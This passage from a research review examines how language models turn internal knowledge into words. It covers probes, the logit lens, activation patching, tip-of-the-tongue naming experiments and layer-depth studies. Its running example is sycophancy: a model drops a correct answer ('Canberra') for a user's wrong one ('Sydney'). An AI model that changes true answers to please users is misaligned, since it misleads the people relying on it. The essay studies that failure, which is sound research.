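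Model size and training also affected the output side more than the input side. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, information rose by 30 per cent at the input tokens and by 46 per cent at the output tokens. Training models to follow instructions barely changed the input side but clearly strengthened the output side. If this also holds for facts, such training changes what a model does with "Canberra" more than whether the model has that answer.

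Waldis and colleagues call their distinction an analytical lens and don't claim that models implement these stages. They acknowledge that the upper layers at input positions already prepare the output, and that the early layers at output positions are still transforming the content. Their tasks also all have one-word answers. In the Canberra case, their method could show that the fact was available while the model read the question, but not whether the model then planned a false message or failed to put a true one into words.

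### Four failures and what each one predicts

Separating these possibilities requires combining probes, the logit lens and patching with two simple tests of behaviour. The first gives the model a hint, such as the first letter of the right word, that makes the word easier to find without stating it. The second, recalibration, adds the same number to the logit margin across many questions.

Researchers first have to check that the answer really is wrong. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterwards, according to an automatic comparison with the expected wording. In 77.3 per cent of cases, the new answer was merely in the wrong format or too wordy. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the answers.

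When an answer is actually wrong, we would expect something different from each of the four failures. The table uses the example of a model that should answer "Canberra" but answers "Sydney".

| Failure | Probes | Logit lens | Patching | Hints | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing | Can't tell the true claim from the false one | "Canberra" has no lasting lead at any layer | No run on a reworded question reliably supplies the answer | Help no more than they would help someone guessing | Doesn't help |
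| Message changed | Find the fact, and perhaps also the decision to depart from it | "Canberra" may lead and then lose, or never lead | Vectors from a neutral run change the city and the rest of the reply with it | A first letter does little; removing the pressure or the incentive restores the answer | Helps only where the departure is uniform |
| Wording failed | Find the fact and the intention to convey it | Related words may rank high while "Canberra" stays low | Supplying the word repairs the name and leaves the rest of the reply as it was | A first letter or a list of options often brings out the word | Helps little, because different words fail in different ways |
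| Output step miscalibrated | Find the fact | "Canberra" is close behind, or leads until the end | Changing the last contributions to the margin is enough | Help if they add enough to the margin | Repairs many answers at once |

No single column is enough to tell the rows apart. A probe that finds the fact rules out the first row but not the other three. The logit lens is weaker still, because a changed message can leave either pattern. The clearest difference between a changed message and failed wording is in the rest of the reply. A patch that turns "Sydney, Australia's largest city" into "Canberra, the seat of government" has changed the message. If the reply already described Canberra and the patch changes only the name, it has repaired the wording.

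Hints help people and models guess words as well as retrieve them. The first letter of Australia's capital narrows the choice of cities even for someone who has never heard of Canberra. Researchers therefore need to compare relevant hints with unrelated ones, as Meyer and Bock did with people. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) uses hints in this causal way to sort the cases in which a model fails to retrieve a word.

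Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate missing knowledge from failed recall by behaviour alone, so their method also works on models whose weights are secret. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and posed each question eight times. A question's grade is

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model *encodes* a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that show it the original passage up to the missing name. It *knows* the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction. For example, one question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the reverse is where Oasis played its first gig.

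The best of the 13 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The gap is this large partly because the definitions require one success for encoding and four for knowledge. Even so, many wrong answers evidently don't come from missing knowledge.

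These recall failures don't fit neatly into any row of the table. Calderon and colleagues compare them to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person has a message but can't find a word for it. Someone who can't remember which band played at the Boardwalk doesn't yet have a message. The fact is in memory, but the person can't retrieve it and so can't choose whether to convey or hide it. When a model gives a wrong answer without being pressured to, a recall failure is another possibility to rule out before attributing the error to wording.

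### What would count as an expression stage

Suppose someone claims that the last eight layers of a model form a late-layer expression stage. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim.

The answer would have to be settled before those layers begin. Patching in the neutral run's vector at the last position, just below the supposed stage, should change the pressured answer to "Canberra". Blocking attention to the user's "Sydney" from that point on should make no difference. These results would show only that the vector determines the answer. The vector might contain both "Canberra" and a signal to agree with the user, which the last layers combine into "Sydney". So researchers would also need to find the answer the model is about to give, and not just the true fact, in the vector that enters the stage.

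If the late layers are the stage that puts content into words, damaging them must leave the content intact. Reiter uses similar evidence from people with brain damage. Some speak coherently and grammatically with a severely restricted vocabulary, yet still have the concepts they lack words for. Others produce streams of words that tell a story without forming sentences. A model with damaged late layers should likewise misname things or garble its grammar while still describing the right city. The evidence has to come from what the damaged model writes rather than from probing its earlier layers, because damage to layer 28 can't affect layer 20 within a single pass.

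Finally, the stage would have to use the same layers to put an honest answer, a flattering answer and a deliberate mistake into words, so removing those layers should harm all three about equally. If removing one late attention head restores "Canberra" under pressure but leaves ordinary answers unchanged, that head affects the choice of content, even though it is close to the output.

A band of layers could pass one of these tests for an uninteresting reason. For instance, if the answer is ready for output by layer 24 of 32, the remaining layers may have little left to do. To count as an expression stage, the band must also be necessary for turning the content into a word.

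### Where the analogy strains

Levelt's formulator retrieves the sounds of words, and much of the best evidence for separate stages in people depends on those sounds. A text model outputs tokens instead, and *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) notes that it has no separate stage for word forms like the one theories of speaking propose. A common word is often a single token, so the model can't retrieve only part of its form.

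Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tested a consequence of this difference. They added varying amounts of random noise to the weights at each of the 40 layers of LLaVA, a model that can name pictures, and compared its errors with those of 88 people with aphasia on the same 175 pictures. For each type of error, they calculated whether the pictures that led patients to make it also led the model to make it. The correlation was 0.32 for errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", and 0.50 for correct answers. It was 0.11 for real words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to the target, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

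One would expect this from a system that chooses words by meaning and doesn't assemble them from sounds. But invented words that do resemble the target matched the patients' pattern at 0.35, and the researchers had made no firm prediction about them. Earlier work had also shown that damaged models produce few sound-alike words, so the prediction was partly informed by known results. Even so, "wording failed" has a narrower meaning for a model than for a person. It can cover a wrong word for the right content, but hardly a case where the speaker recalls only part of a word's sound.

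Models do have some information about sound, since they can write rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses this ability to examine another weak point of the analogy. In Levelt's account, at least part of the message exists before its words. A transformer runs all its layers for every token, so it might settle the content of a reply at the start or work it out again for each token.

Nicole Ma and Nick Rui gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. In large models, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word about eight tokens before the model wrote it. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probes had found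 the rhyme there too. Those models kept relying on the word "fright" itself. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues for defining planning by its effects for this reason. A model that represents "Austin" before it writes "is" is working backwards from a goal only if the representation causes it to write "is". By this standard, few of the models that Ma and Rui tested have shown anything like a message that precedes and shapes a whole phrase. The tests used couplets and ordinary text, however, and the results may not extend to arguments with a user, because a decision to agree may be easier to carry from token to token than a particular word.

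Researchers also disagree about whether models intend to communicate anything, and a message is by definition something a speaker has decided to convey. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that models don't. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack such intentions, partly because training teaches them only which tokens tend to follow which. They add that a model represents "bat" by the same vector in either sense. That is true of each token's initial vector, but the model's layers then add information from the surrounding text.

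The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen disagree, arguing that words can refer to things because of their history of use in a community, and that a model inherits this history through its training text. In their view, if reference requires any intention, it is a very slight one, such as a general intention to use words as the community does. They see no clear argument that models can have even that intention, or that they can't.

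Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that a person choosing among several wordings is usually choosing among ways of conveying the same thing, whereas a model that draws its next token at random may be choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney". This difference matters whichever side is right. In such a case the model had not settled on a message before the draw, and the token drawn determines which answer the rest of the reply supports.

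Experiments can use a weaker definition of a message that doesn't require an intention. Under this definition, a message is information inside the network that exists before the words, shapes several of them, and changes them together when researchers alter it. If the user's claim has become part of the message, the model should go on to describe a harbour city when asked about the capital. A constant bias toward whatever name the user mentioned would change only the name.

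## Naming experiments: words a model recognises but cannot produce

Naming is the most direct test of a wording failure. Someone who asks which word fits a definition has already supplied the meaning, so the model only has to produce the word. The request also gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, whereas a user who insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney might. If the model knows the word but still can't produce it, neither flattery nor concealment explains the failure.

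In *Knowing Without Naming*, published in November 2026, Yuhan Xia and colleagues adapted Brown and McNeill's tip-of-the-tongue experiment to language models. One of their definitions, for the word "unilateralism", describes the belief that countries should run their foreign relations independently, without consulting others. The model Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When given four words to choose from, it picked "unilateralism" in each of four orderings. When told that the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts, but it never did so in 20 further attempts without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter.

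### Twenty-one attempts and a first letter

Few cases are as clear as this one, so the researchers measured how often the pattern occurs in six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. They collected 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and removed proper names and definitions that gave away part of the answer. A language model then reworded each definition so that the six models couldn't continue a memorized dictionary entry. It also listed other words that should count as correct.

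Each model made one attempt using the most probable token at every step and 20 attempts using random draws. Xia and colleagues counted a failure only if no acceptable word appeared in any of them. This doesn't prove that the word could never appear. If a model produces a word with probability p on each draw, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row is

(1 − p)^20

which is about 12 per cent for p = 0.1. By this standard, the models failed on 15 to 29 per cent of the English words and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design.

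The researchers then tested recognition by showing the model the definition with four options: the right word, a word spelled similarly where one was available, a word with a related meaning, and a random word of similar length and frequency. They rotated the options through four orderings. They counted a word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three orderings, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in one or none. Among the words the model had failed to produce, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

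Finally, the researchers repeated the naming question with a hint, the word's first letter in English or its first character in Chinese. They compared the results with a retry without the hint, because the models would produce some words in 20 new attempts anyway. The table shows the share of previously failed words that the models then produced.

| Second round of attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
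| Plain retry, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter added about 50 percentage points in English, and the correct character added about 30 in Chinese. The gain appeared in every model in both languages. Three annotators checked the failed English items by hand, and the gain was the same on the 330 that a majority judged to have a single answer. It therefore doesn't seem to come from definitions that fit several words, where a letter would only show which one the questioner wanted.

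### Recognising, searching or retrieving

A model could pass the recognition test without knowing the word, by working out which option best fits the definition. To see how often this might happen, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with the wrong word that best fitted the definition. In English, the four models they tested consistently chose this decoy in 29 to 41 per cent of cases. When the researchers restored the right answer, the models chose it roughly 50 to 60 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Working out the best fit can therefore explain some of the recognition, but probably not all.

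The ratio of 11.2 to 1 depends heavily on how easy the test is. With three distractors that all closely fitted the definition, it fell to 5.7 to 1. In four models, the researchers also required a correct definition of the word, and the ratio fell to 3.9 to 1. When they counted a word as unrecognised if the model failed either requirement or gave an ambiguous result, the ratio was 1.7 to 1 in English, and in Chinese the unrecognised words became the majority. Recognised words still outnumbered unrecognised ones in English, but the ratio does not measure how many missing words a model "really" knows.

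The hint is better evidence than the recognition test because the model has to produce the word itself. When given a correct letter, the model produced 63 per cent of the English words it had recognised, but also 49 per cent of those it had not. Words seem to range from easy to hard for a model to retrieve, with no sharp boundary between those it has and those it lacks.

The hint might work for a different reason. A model told that the word begins with "u" might search its stored words beginning with that letter and choose the one that fits best. In that case, "unilateralism" needn't have been active at all when the model answered "isolationism". Both explanations rule out simple ignorance, because both require the model to have stored the word and linked it to its meaning. But a comparison with the human tip-of-the-tongue state also requires the model to have been close to the right word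 when it failed, and this second explanation doesn't require that.

When the researchers wrote definitions for invented words and gave the first letter, the models produced none of them in 1,600 English trials. This rules out the possibility that the models freely assemble letters into words, but not that they search their stored words, since a search would never find an invented one. When the letter belonged to a decoy, a real word that didn't fit the definition, the models produced the decoy less than half as often as they produced the right word on the same items. A search would also give this result, because the decoy fits less well.

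The third comparison is harder to explain as constrained search. When a decoy fitted the definition about as well as the right answer, the models still reached the right answer more often, 62 per cent of the time against 33 per cent for the decoy. But this result rests on only 44 English definitions, the uncertainty range for the difference is 8 to 48 percentage points, and the Chinese data show no such preference. Retrieval has slightly more support in English, but constrained search remains possible.

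### Factual questions and first tokens

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a similar hint for factual questions. They wrote the answer's first token into the reply and let the model continue, instead of telling it how the answer begins. They tested 16 open models, and their main results include only questions whose answers have at least two tokens, so that the hint was never the whole answer. Depending on the model, the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in every model.

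These errors are milder than the naming failures. Sok and colleagues counted an error after one attempt rather than 21. In about two fifths of the errors by the two largest Llama-3.1 models they tested, a correct start was among the model's likely first tokens. A token also often reveals more of a word than a letter does.

The researchers' best control tests whether the hint merely helps the model guess, as "P" might help it guess Paris as the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a city, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had given about equal probability to the right and wrong starts, and left out questions where a correct start was already among the model's main candidates. If the hint worked only as a clue, the model should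 continue "L" to London as confidently as "P" to Paris.

The four models in this test changed their original answers about as often after a wrong start as after a right one. But they continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. They evidently had a little information about the answer that the hint didn't supply. When the researchers had one model try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it scored highest, accuracy improved only slightly, because the model's own wrong start usually scored higher than the right one.

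A model can start a wrong answer because the probability of the right one is split among several wordings, a cause with no close human equivalent. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the possible beginnings "Saint", "C" and "St" probabilities of 0.24, 0.13 and 0.12, and gave "Mos", which starts a different answer, 0.31. The right answer had about half the total probability, but the model started with "Mos" because it selects among individual tokens rather than whole answers.

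Across nine chat models, Yeom and colleagues found that 16 to 47 per cent of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 0.2 on tokens that could begin the right answer. These figures overstate how often the model had the answer. In about 80 per cent of these cases, the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. The model may have given "Adam" a high probability because of Levine, not Smith. The clearer cases, in which the model's first token couldn't begin the right answer, make up only 3 to 10 per cent of all errors. In the larger chat models, these mostly occur because a rival token is more probable, rather than because the right answer's probability is split among several tokens.

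Calderon and colleagues conclude more broadly that recall, rather than storage, limits the strongest models' accuracy on facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 85 per cent of the popular ones but only 63 per cent of the obscure ones.

GPT-5 answered fewer questions correctly when the question reversed the order in which the source text introduced the two names. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder than questions that kept the original order for any of the 13 models. As with "unilateralism", the models could pick out an answer that they had trouble producing.

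Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but didn't directly know, but only 5 to 20 per cent of those they hadn't stored. If reasoning worked mainly by deducing or guessing answers, one would expect a smaller difference, since each question is about a single fact and needs no chain of inference. Xia and colleagues found something similar with words. Asking the models to think step by step, without any hint, added 31 points over an equal number of plain retries in English, but only 6 in Chinese.

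The findings from the two lines of work are not fully consistent. When Xia and colleagues ran their own letter test on 300 facts, giving the models the correct first letter or digit helped them produce only 2 per cent of the answers they had recognised but failed to recall. The facts were national capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers, and the first digit of a product is little help in calculating the rest. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every failure to recall a fact as a missing word.

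### Inside the model before it names something

These experiments infer what a model knows from what it writes. Cárdenas Piepereit instead looked at the activations of three small models while they read descriptions of 200 everyday objects. For each description, he took the vector at the point where the name would come next and ranked the right name and ten others by how similar their vectors were to it. The score is the average of 1 divided by the right name's rank, so it is 1 if the right name always comes first and about 0.27 by chance. The best layers of the three models scored 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91.

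In the middle layers, little of this information was ready for output. Halfway through each model, the logit lens ranked the right name barely better than chance. Three quarters of the way through SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the comparison of vectors scored 0.82 and the logit lens scored 0.39. Removing the directions most closely tied to the name's first token and its input vectors also changed the comparison very little. The middle layers may therefore represent the object before the word becomes available, which would resemble a message before formulation. But similarity between two vectors doesn't show whether they represent the object or the word, or whether the model uses the information to find the name.

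To study naming failures, Cárdenas Piepereit took objects that a model couldn't name but whose description it could pick out, and paired them with similar objects that it named correctly. The vectors for the unnamed objects were not measurably further from the right name. However, when he copied ("patched") the vectors for a whole description into a prompt without one, the probability of the right name rose roughly 5 to 12 times less for the unnamed objects than for the named ones.

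So the information was weaker, but still present, when naming failed. With 15 to 34 pairs per model, the similarity result can't establish that the vectors were equally good. Another test measured whether a description and its paraphrase produced similar vectors. In Phi-3-mini, the vectors were about as similar for unnamed objects as for named ones. In SmolLM2 they were less similar for unnamed objects, but that difference didn't hold up in every check.

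### Asking the model whether it knows

People usually notice when a word is on the tip of their tongue. To test whether models do too, Xia and colleagues let them reply with the word, with "TOT" if they felt they knew it but couldn't retrieve it, or with "DK" if they didn't know it. On the unilateralism question, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" again. When the researchers rejected that answer and offered the same choices, it replied "DK", although it could recognise "unilateralism" and produce it when given one letter.

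This was typical. The researchers compared the odds of a "TOT" reply for words the model recognised with the odds for words it didn't:

odds ratio = odds of "TOT" for recognised words ÷ odds of "TOT" for unrecognised words

A ratio of 1 means that the reply carries no information about which kind of failure occurred. After a rejected answer, the ratio was 1.06, with an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest relationship is possible. How often a model gave the reply depended far more on the model than on the words. In a wider comparison of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B gave it 4 times on the English set and Mistral-7B gave it 1,468 times, while the number of recognised failures differed only about fourfold.

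Signals computed from the models did better at the simpler task of telling successful naming from failure. These signals included how much the 20 sampled answers varied and the probability a model gave to its own answer being correct, but neither reliably told recognised failures from unrecognised ones. A probe on the activations also predicted failure, but less accurately than the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word. The probe may mostly have detected which words are hard for every model, rather than anything specific to the model's own memory.

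Models judge their own knowledge somewhat better before they answer, but this ability is fragile. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models whether they could answer a question correctly, then compared the probability of "yes" with whether the answer was right. A model's score was the chance that a question it got right had received a higher probability of "yes" than one it got wrong. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5.

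After Fu and colleagues trained the models on more facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which ones they got right. Qwen2.5-3B went from 39 to 51 per cent correct, while its score for judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. A model can therefore learn an answer without getting better at reporting that it knows it. When a model gives a wrong answer, asking it can't settle whether it had the right one.

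### From missing words to sycophancy

In a failure of formulation, the model has the right content but cannot produce the word for it, and the naming experiments only partly show this. When Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism", it may have identified the right idea and found the wrong name, or it may have thought the definition described isolationism and named that idea correctly. The letter "u" would help in both cases, though in the second it would do so by making the model reconsider the idea. Asking the model to explain what it meant by its wrong answer would help to separate the two cases. Xia and colleagues ran a different test, in which models defined the right word.

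The experiments show that a model with no incentive to mislead can persistently give a wrong answer, even though it can produce the right one after a small hint or some reasoning. They don't show that models have separate stages for meaning and word form like those in Levelt's theory.

Unlike these failures, the Canberra case starts with a correct answer. The model has already written "Canberra" when the user suggests Sydney, so difficulty in finding the name is unlikely to explain the change. Studies of sycophancy start from questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, whereas Xia and colleagues start from words that it fails to produce in 21 neutral attempts. A question that qualifies for one kind of study is therefore normally excluded from the other.

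A first-letter hint would not work as a test when the user is pressing a wrong answer, either. Telling the model that Australia's capital begins with "C" makes "Canberra" easier to find, but it also tells the model that the user is wrong. If the model then returned to "Canberra", the hint might have helped it find the word, or it might have signalled that disagreeing with the user was acceptable.

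Weak recall could still look like sycophancy. Suppose a model answers a neutral question correctly in only 6 of 20 attempts, and the researcher happens to see one of the six. If the answer changes after the user objects, the model may just have made another unreliable attempt. Repeating the neutral question many times would show which answers are this unreliable, and asking again without an objection would show how often they change on their own.

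## Do the last layers only put an answer into words?

A model that answers "isolationism" when given a definition of unilateralism may have the right idea but the wrong word, or it may have the wrong idea. Researchers can try to tell which by following the answer through the layers. If the last layers only put a settled answer into words, earlier layers should already have determined its content, and the last layers should change only its form. Most research on this uses ordinary tasks, in which nobody pushes the model to answer wrongly.

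### Deleting and swapping layers

The best-known proposal for a sequence of stages comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, all small by current standards. Without retraining, the models typically kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy in predicting the next token. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly held up after that swap.

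From these results and others, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) split single words into two tokens and found examples where this joining failed. After "advance" and "d", a model could continue as if the "d" began a new word, such as "draft" or "diet". The next layers build up information about meaning and context but make little progress towards a particular next token. From about halfway, the model turns this information into candidate tokens. The last few layers then remove information that is no longer needed and adjust how confident the prediction is.

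The evidence for the two later stages comes partly from individual neurons in the MLPs. Some neurons mainly raise the scores of particular tokens, and others mainly lower them. Neurons that raise scores become common around the middle of the network and peak at about 85 per cent of its depth. In the last few layers, neurons that lower scores outnumber them. Lad and colleagues think that many such neurons combine to predict the next token. In one test, probes on groups of neurons were better than a probe on any single neuron at predicting whether the next token would be "-ing".

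Turning meaning into candidate tokens resembles formulation, but a neuron that makes "Sydney" more likely and "Canberra" less likely affects the choice of content as well as the choice of word. Counting such neurons can't separate the two. Lad and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models sometimes move from a correct token to an incorrect one in the final layers, so these layers do more than refine the wording of a settled answer.

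The deletion results are ambiguous too. If a model still answers correctly without layer 20, that layer may have contributed little, or other layers may have made up for its absence. Lad and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, redundancy. They also warn that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that averages over many tokens may hide how a model handles any particular kind of token.

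### What the second half of a model does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) later found a sharper change near the middle of the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, they ran Llama-3.1-70B on school maths problems and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the next token about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens, which applies the final output step to earlier layers, showed the model's prediction starting to approach its final form at around the same depth.

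A message shapes several words, so its information has to carry over from one token to the next. If the second half of the network barely affects later tokens, the information that lasts was probably written in the first half. However, the test kept the text fixed, so it left out any effect a late layer has by changing the output word. For example, if a late layer changes the output from "Canberra" to "Sydney", the rest of the reply has to fit the new word.

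Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems use deeper layers. When they compared a small Qwen model with a larger one, each layer of the small model best matched the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. So if there is an expression stage, it would be easier to define as a fraction of the network's depth than as a fixed number of layers. But most of the main experiments used only ten example problems.

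The depth a model needs depends on the word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tracked the layer at which the eventual output token first ranked top in four models. In two models with 32 layers each, this happened at about layer 5 on average for words such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. For answers of three tokens, such as "New York City", one of these models needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. So there is no single layer at which a model switches from working out content to choosing words.

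Gupta and colleagues found that in multiple-choice tasks, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. To check this, they copied a vector from a run in which the model labeled a text "positive" or "negative" into a run in which it answered a question with A, B, C or D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later layer.

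If models choose among the options in the second half of their layers, late layers do more than express a settled answer. But some of the late switching between A and B may be the model matching a letter to an answer it has already chosen. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separated the choice of an answer from the choice of a letter by changing which letter went with which option, and it examined positions in the prompt before the final one. Shortly after the last option, the models had already chosen an option by its content. They matched it to the right letter only close to the output.

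Here a model does appear to choose the content first and then find how to express it, and the evidence includes interventions as well as readings. This kind of expression is very simple, though, because the model only has to look up the letter in the prompt, whereas a speaker has to retrieve a word from memory.

### The right concept in the wrong language

The strongest case for a late stage that finds words comes from translation. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, translate single words. The researchers started with 400 concepts, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and collected acceptable words for each concept in every language. The models translated from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs.

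Suppose the model has to translate the Spanish word "gato" into Marathi. With the logit lens, the researchers might find "cat" in a middle layer and a wrong Marathi word at the end. They would then say that the model solved the task but failed at translation. They counted a task as solved if any earlier layer gave a correct word in any language except the source language. The final answer had to be a correct word in the target language. From these counts they calculated how much of the failure was due to translation:

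translation share = (words solved in an earlier layer − words correct at the end) ÷ words wrong at the end

For example, if a model solves 8 words out of 10 but gets only 4 right at the end, the share is (8 − 4) ÷ 6, or two thirds. In the remaining failures, the model never found the meaning. The table gives averages over all target languages.

| Source language | Solved in an earlier layer, Aya-23 | Translation share, Aya-23 | Translation share, Llama-3.1 |
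|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Translation accounted for more than half of the failures in 65 per cent of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78 per cent for Llama-3.1. The highest share was 91.1 per cent, when Llama-3.1 translated from Spanish into Marathi. Aya-23 does badly with Telugu, however, because it usually doesn't understand the source word and so has little to translate.

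Successful answers seem to form in the same way. More than nine in ten of the correct final words had appeared in an earlier layer in another language, most often English. The switch to the target language came mainly in the last four layers.

Bafna and colleagues observed these layers without altering them, but *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* provides causal evidence for a late choice of language in another setting. It traced how a trigger in the prompt makes a model switch to French. The MLP in the last layer turned the trigger's signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounted for about 63 per cent of the total effect.

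These results are close to what an expression stage would produce, but the method favors that interpretation. A word counts as solved if any layer gives a match in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer must be correct in the target language. Whether a word is solved also depends somewhat on the target language, which it wouldn't if the stages were independent. In Aya-23, the solved share was 32.9 percentage points higher for Spanish to English than for Spanish to Amharic.

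It is also unclear whether the models know the words they fail to produce. A tourist who wants a spoon but has never learned the local word can't produce it, even with a hint. A model that fails to produce the Marathi word for "cat" may not have learned it either. Giving the model the first letter or a list of options, as in the naming experiments, would help show whether it knows the word. In a small test on four language pairs, a version of Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved about as many words as the smaller version but gave the correct final answer for more of them. The larger model may know more words or be better at retrieving them.

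The biggest limitation for the Canberra case is that the user writes in English. When the target language was English, correct words appeared early and stayed to the end, and Bafna and colleagues suggest there may be little or no translation stage. Layers that turn the concept of a cat into a Marathi word may do nothing comparable when the answer is "Canberra". The study also covers only single words, and solving the task would be harder to define for a whole sentence.

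### Chicago before Springfield

In the translation study, the concept stays the same while the word changes. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, found cases where the leading answer itself seems to change late. They tested 18 language models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but many people think of Chicago. The test had 42 such places and 20 for comparison, such as France, where few people would choose Marseille over Paris.

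At every layer, Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate the margin

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

A negative margin means the wrong answer leads. The "change of mind" score measures how far the margin recovers from its lowest point, counting only the part below zero. If the margin falls to −3 and ends at +2, the score is 3. If it falls to −3 and ends at −1, the score is 2. If it never goes below zero, the score is 0. A second measure is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead.

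On the capitals task, both measures were higher for places like Illinois than for places like France. On average, OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital later. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city at every depth, and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest model tested, favoured the capital throughout. Reversals were generally strongest in medium-sized models. In logic problems and in sentences such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother", however, a tempting wrong answer delayed the right one without raising the change-of-mind score.

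Measures of how the model's answer developed across layers also helped predict people's accuracy, response times and hesitations, beyond what its final output could predict.

Australia's capital, like that of Illinois, is not its largest city, so "Sydney" might be the top-ranked answer in a model's middle layers even when no user has mentioned it. Before attributing this to a user's mistake, a researcher needs to compare the conversation with a run in which the user suggests no answer.

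If the logit lens shows the model's provisional answer, the late layers in these cases replace one answer with another. They would then be correcting the content, not just putting it into words. But an incorrect but plausible city that ranks first at layer 20 may never have been the model's answer in any useful sense.

### What the logit lens can miss

The logit lens misses an answer that is present in a form the output step can't yet use. For example, with Cárdenas Piepereit's object descriptions, comparing vectors identified the right name in the middle layers much better than the lens did.

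*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) found a similar gap using interventions. It studied models that listen to recordings and judge whether the speaker has a cognitive impairment. The lens didn't match the accuracy of the models' answers until about two thirds of the way through the layers, yet 77 to 92 per cent of the neurons selected for their influence on the answer were in earlier layers. In the middle layers of one model, the lens ranked the cases the wrong way round. The vectors may have used a different format at that depth, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model first favoured the opposite diagnosis and then switched.

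However, some hidden information has little effect on the answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) split the vectors of models that recognise emotion in speech into a part that the output step can read and a part that it can't. Replacing the readable part changed more answers than a random replacement did, by 2 to 36 percentage points. Replacing the unreadable part had an effect of at most about 2 percentage points. In the one case tested layer by layer, this effect was strongest in the middle of the network and faded towards the output.

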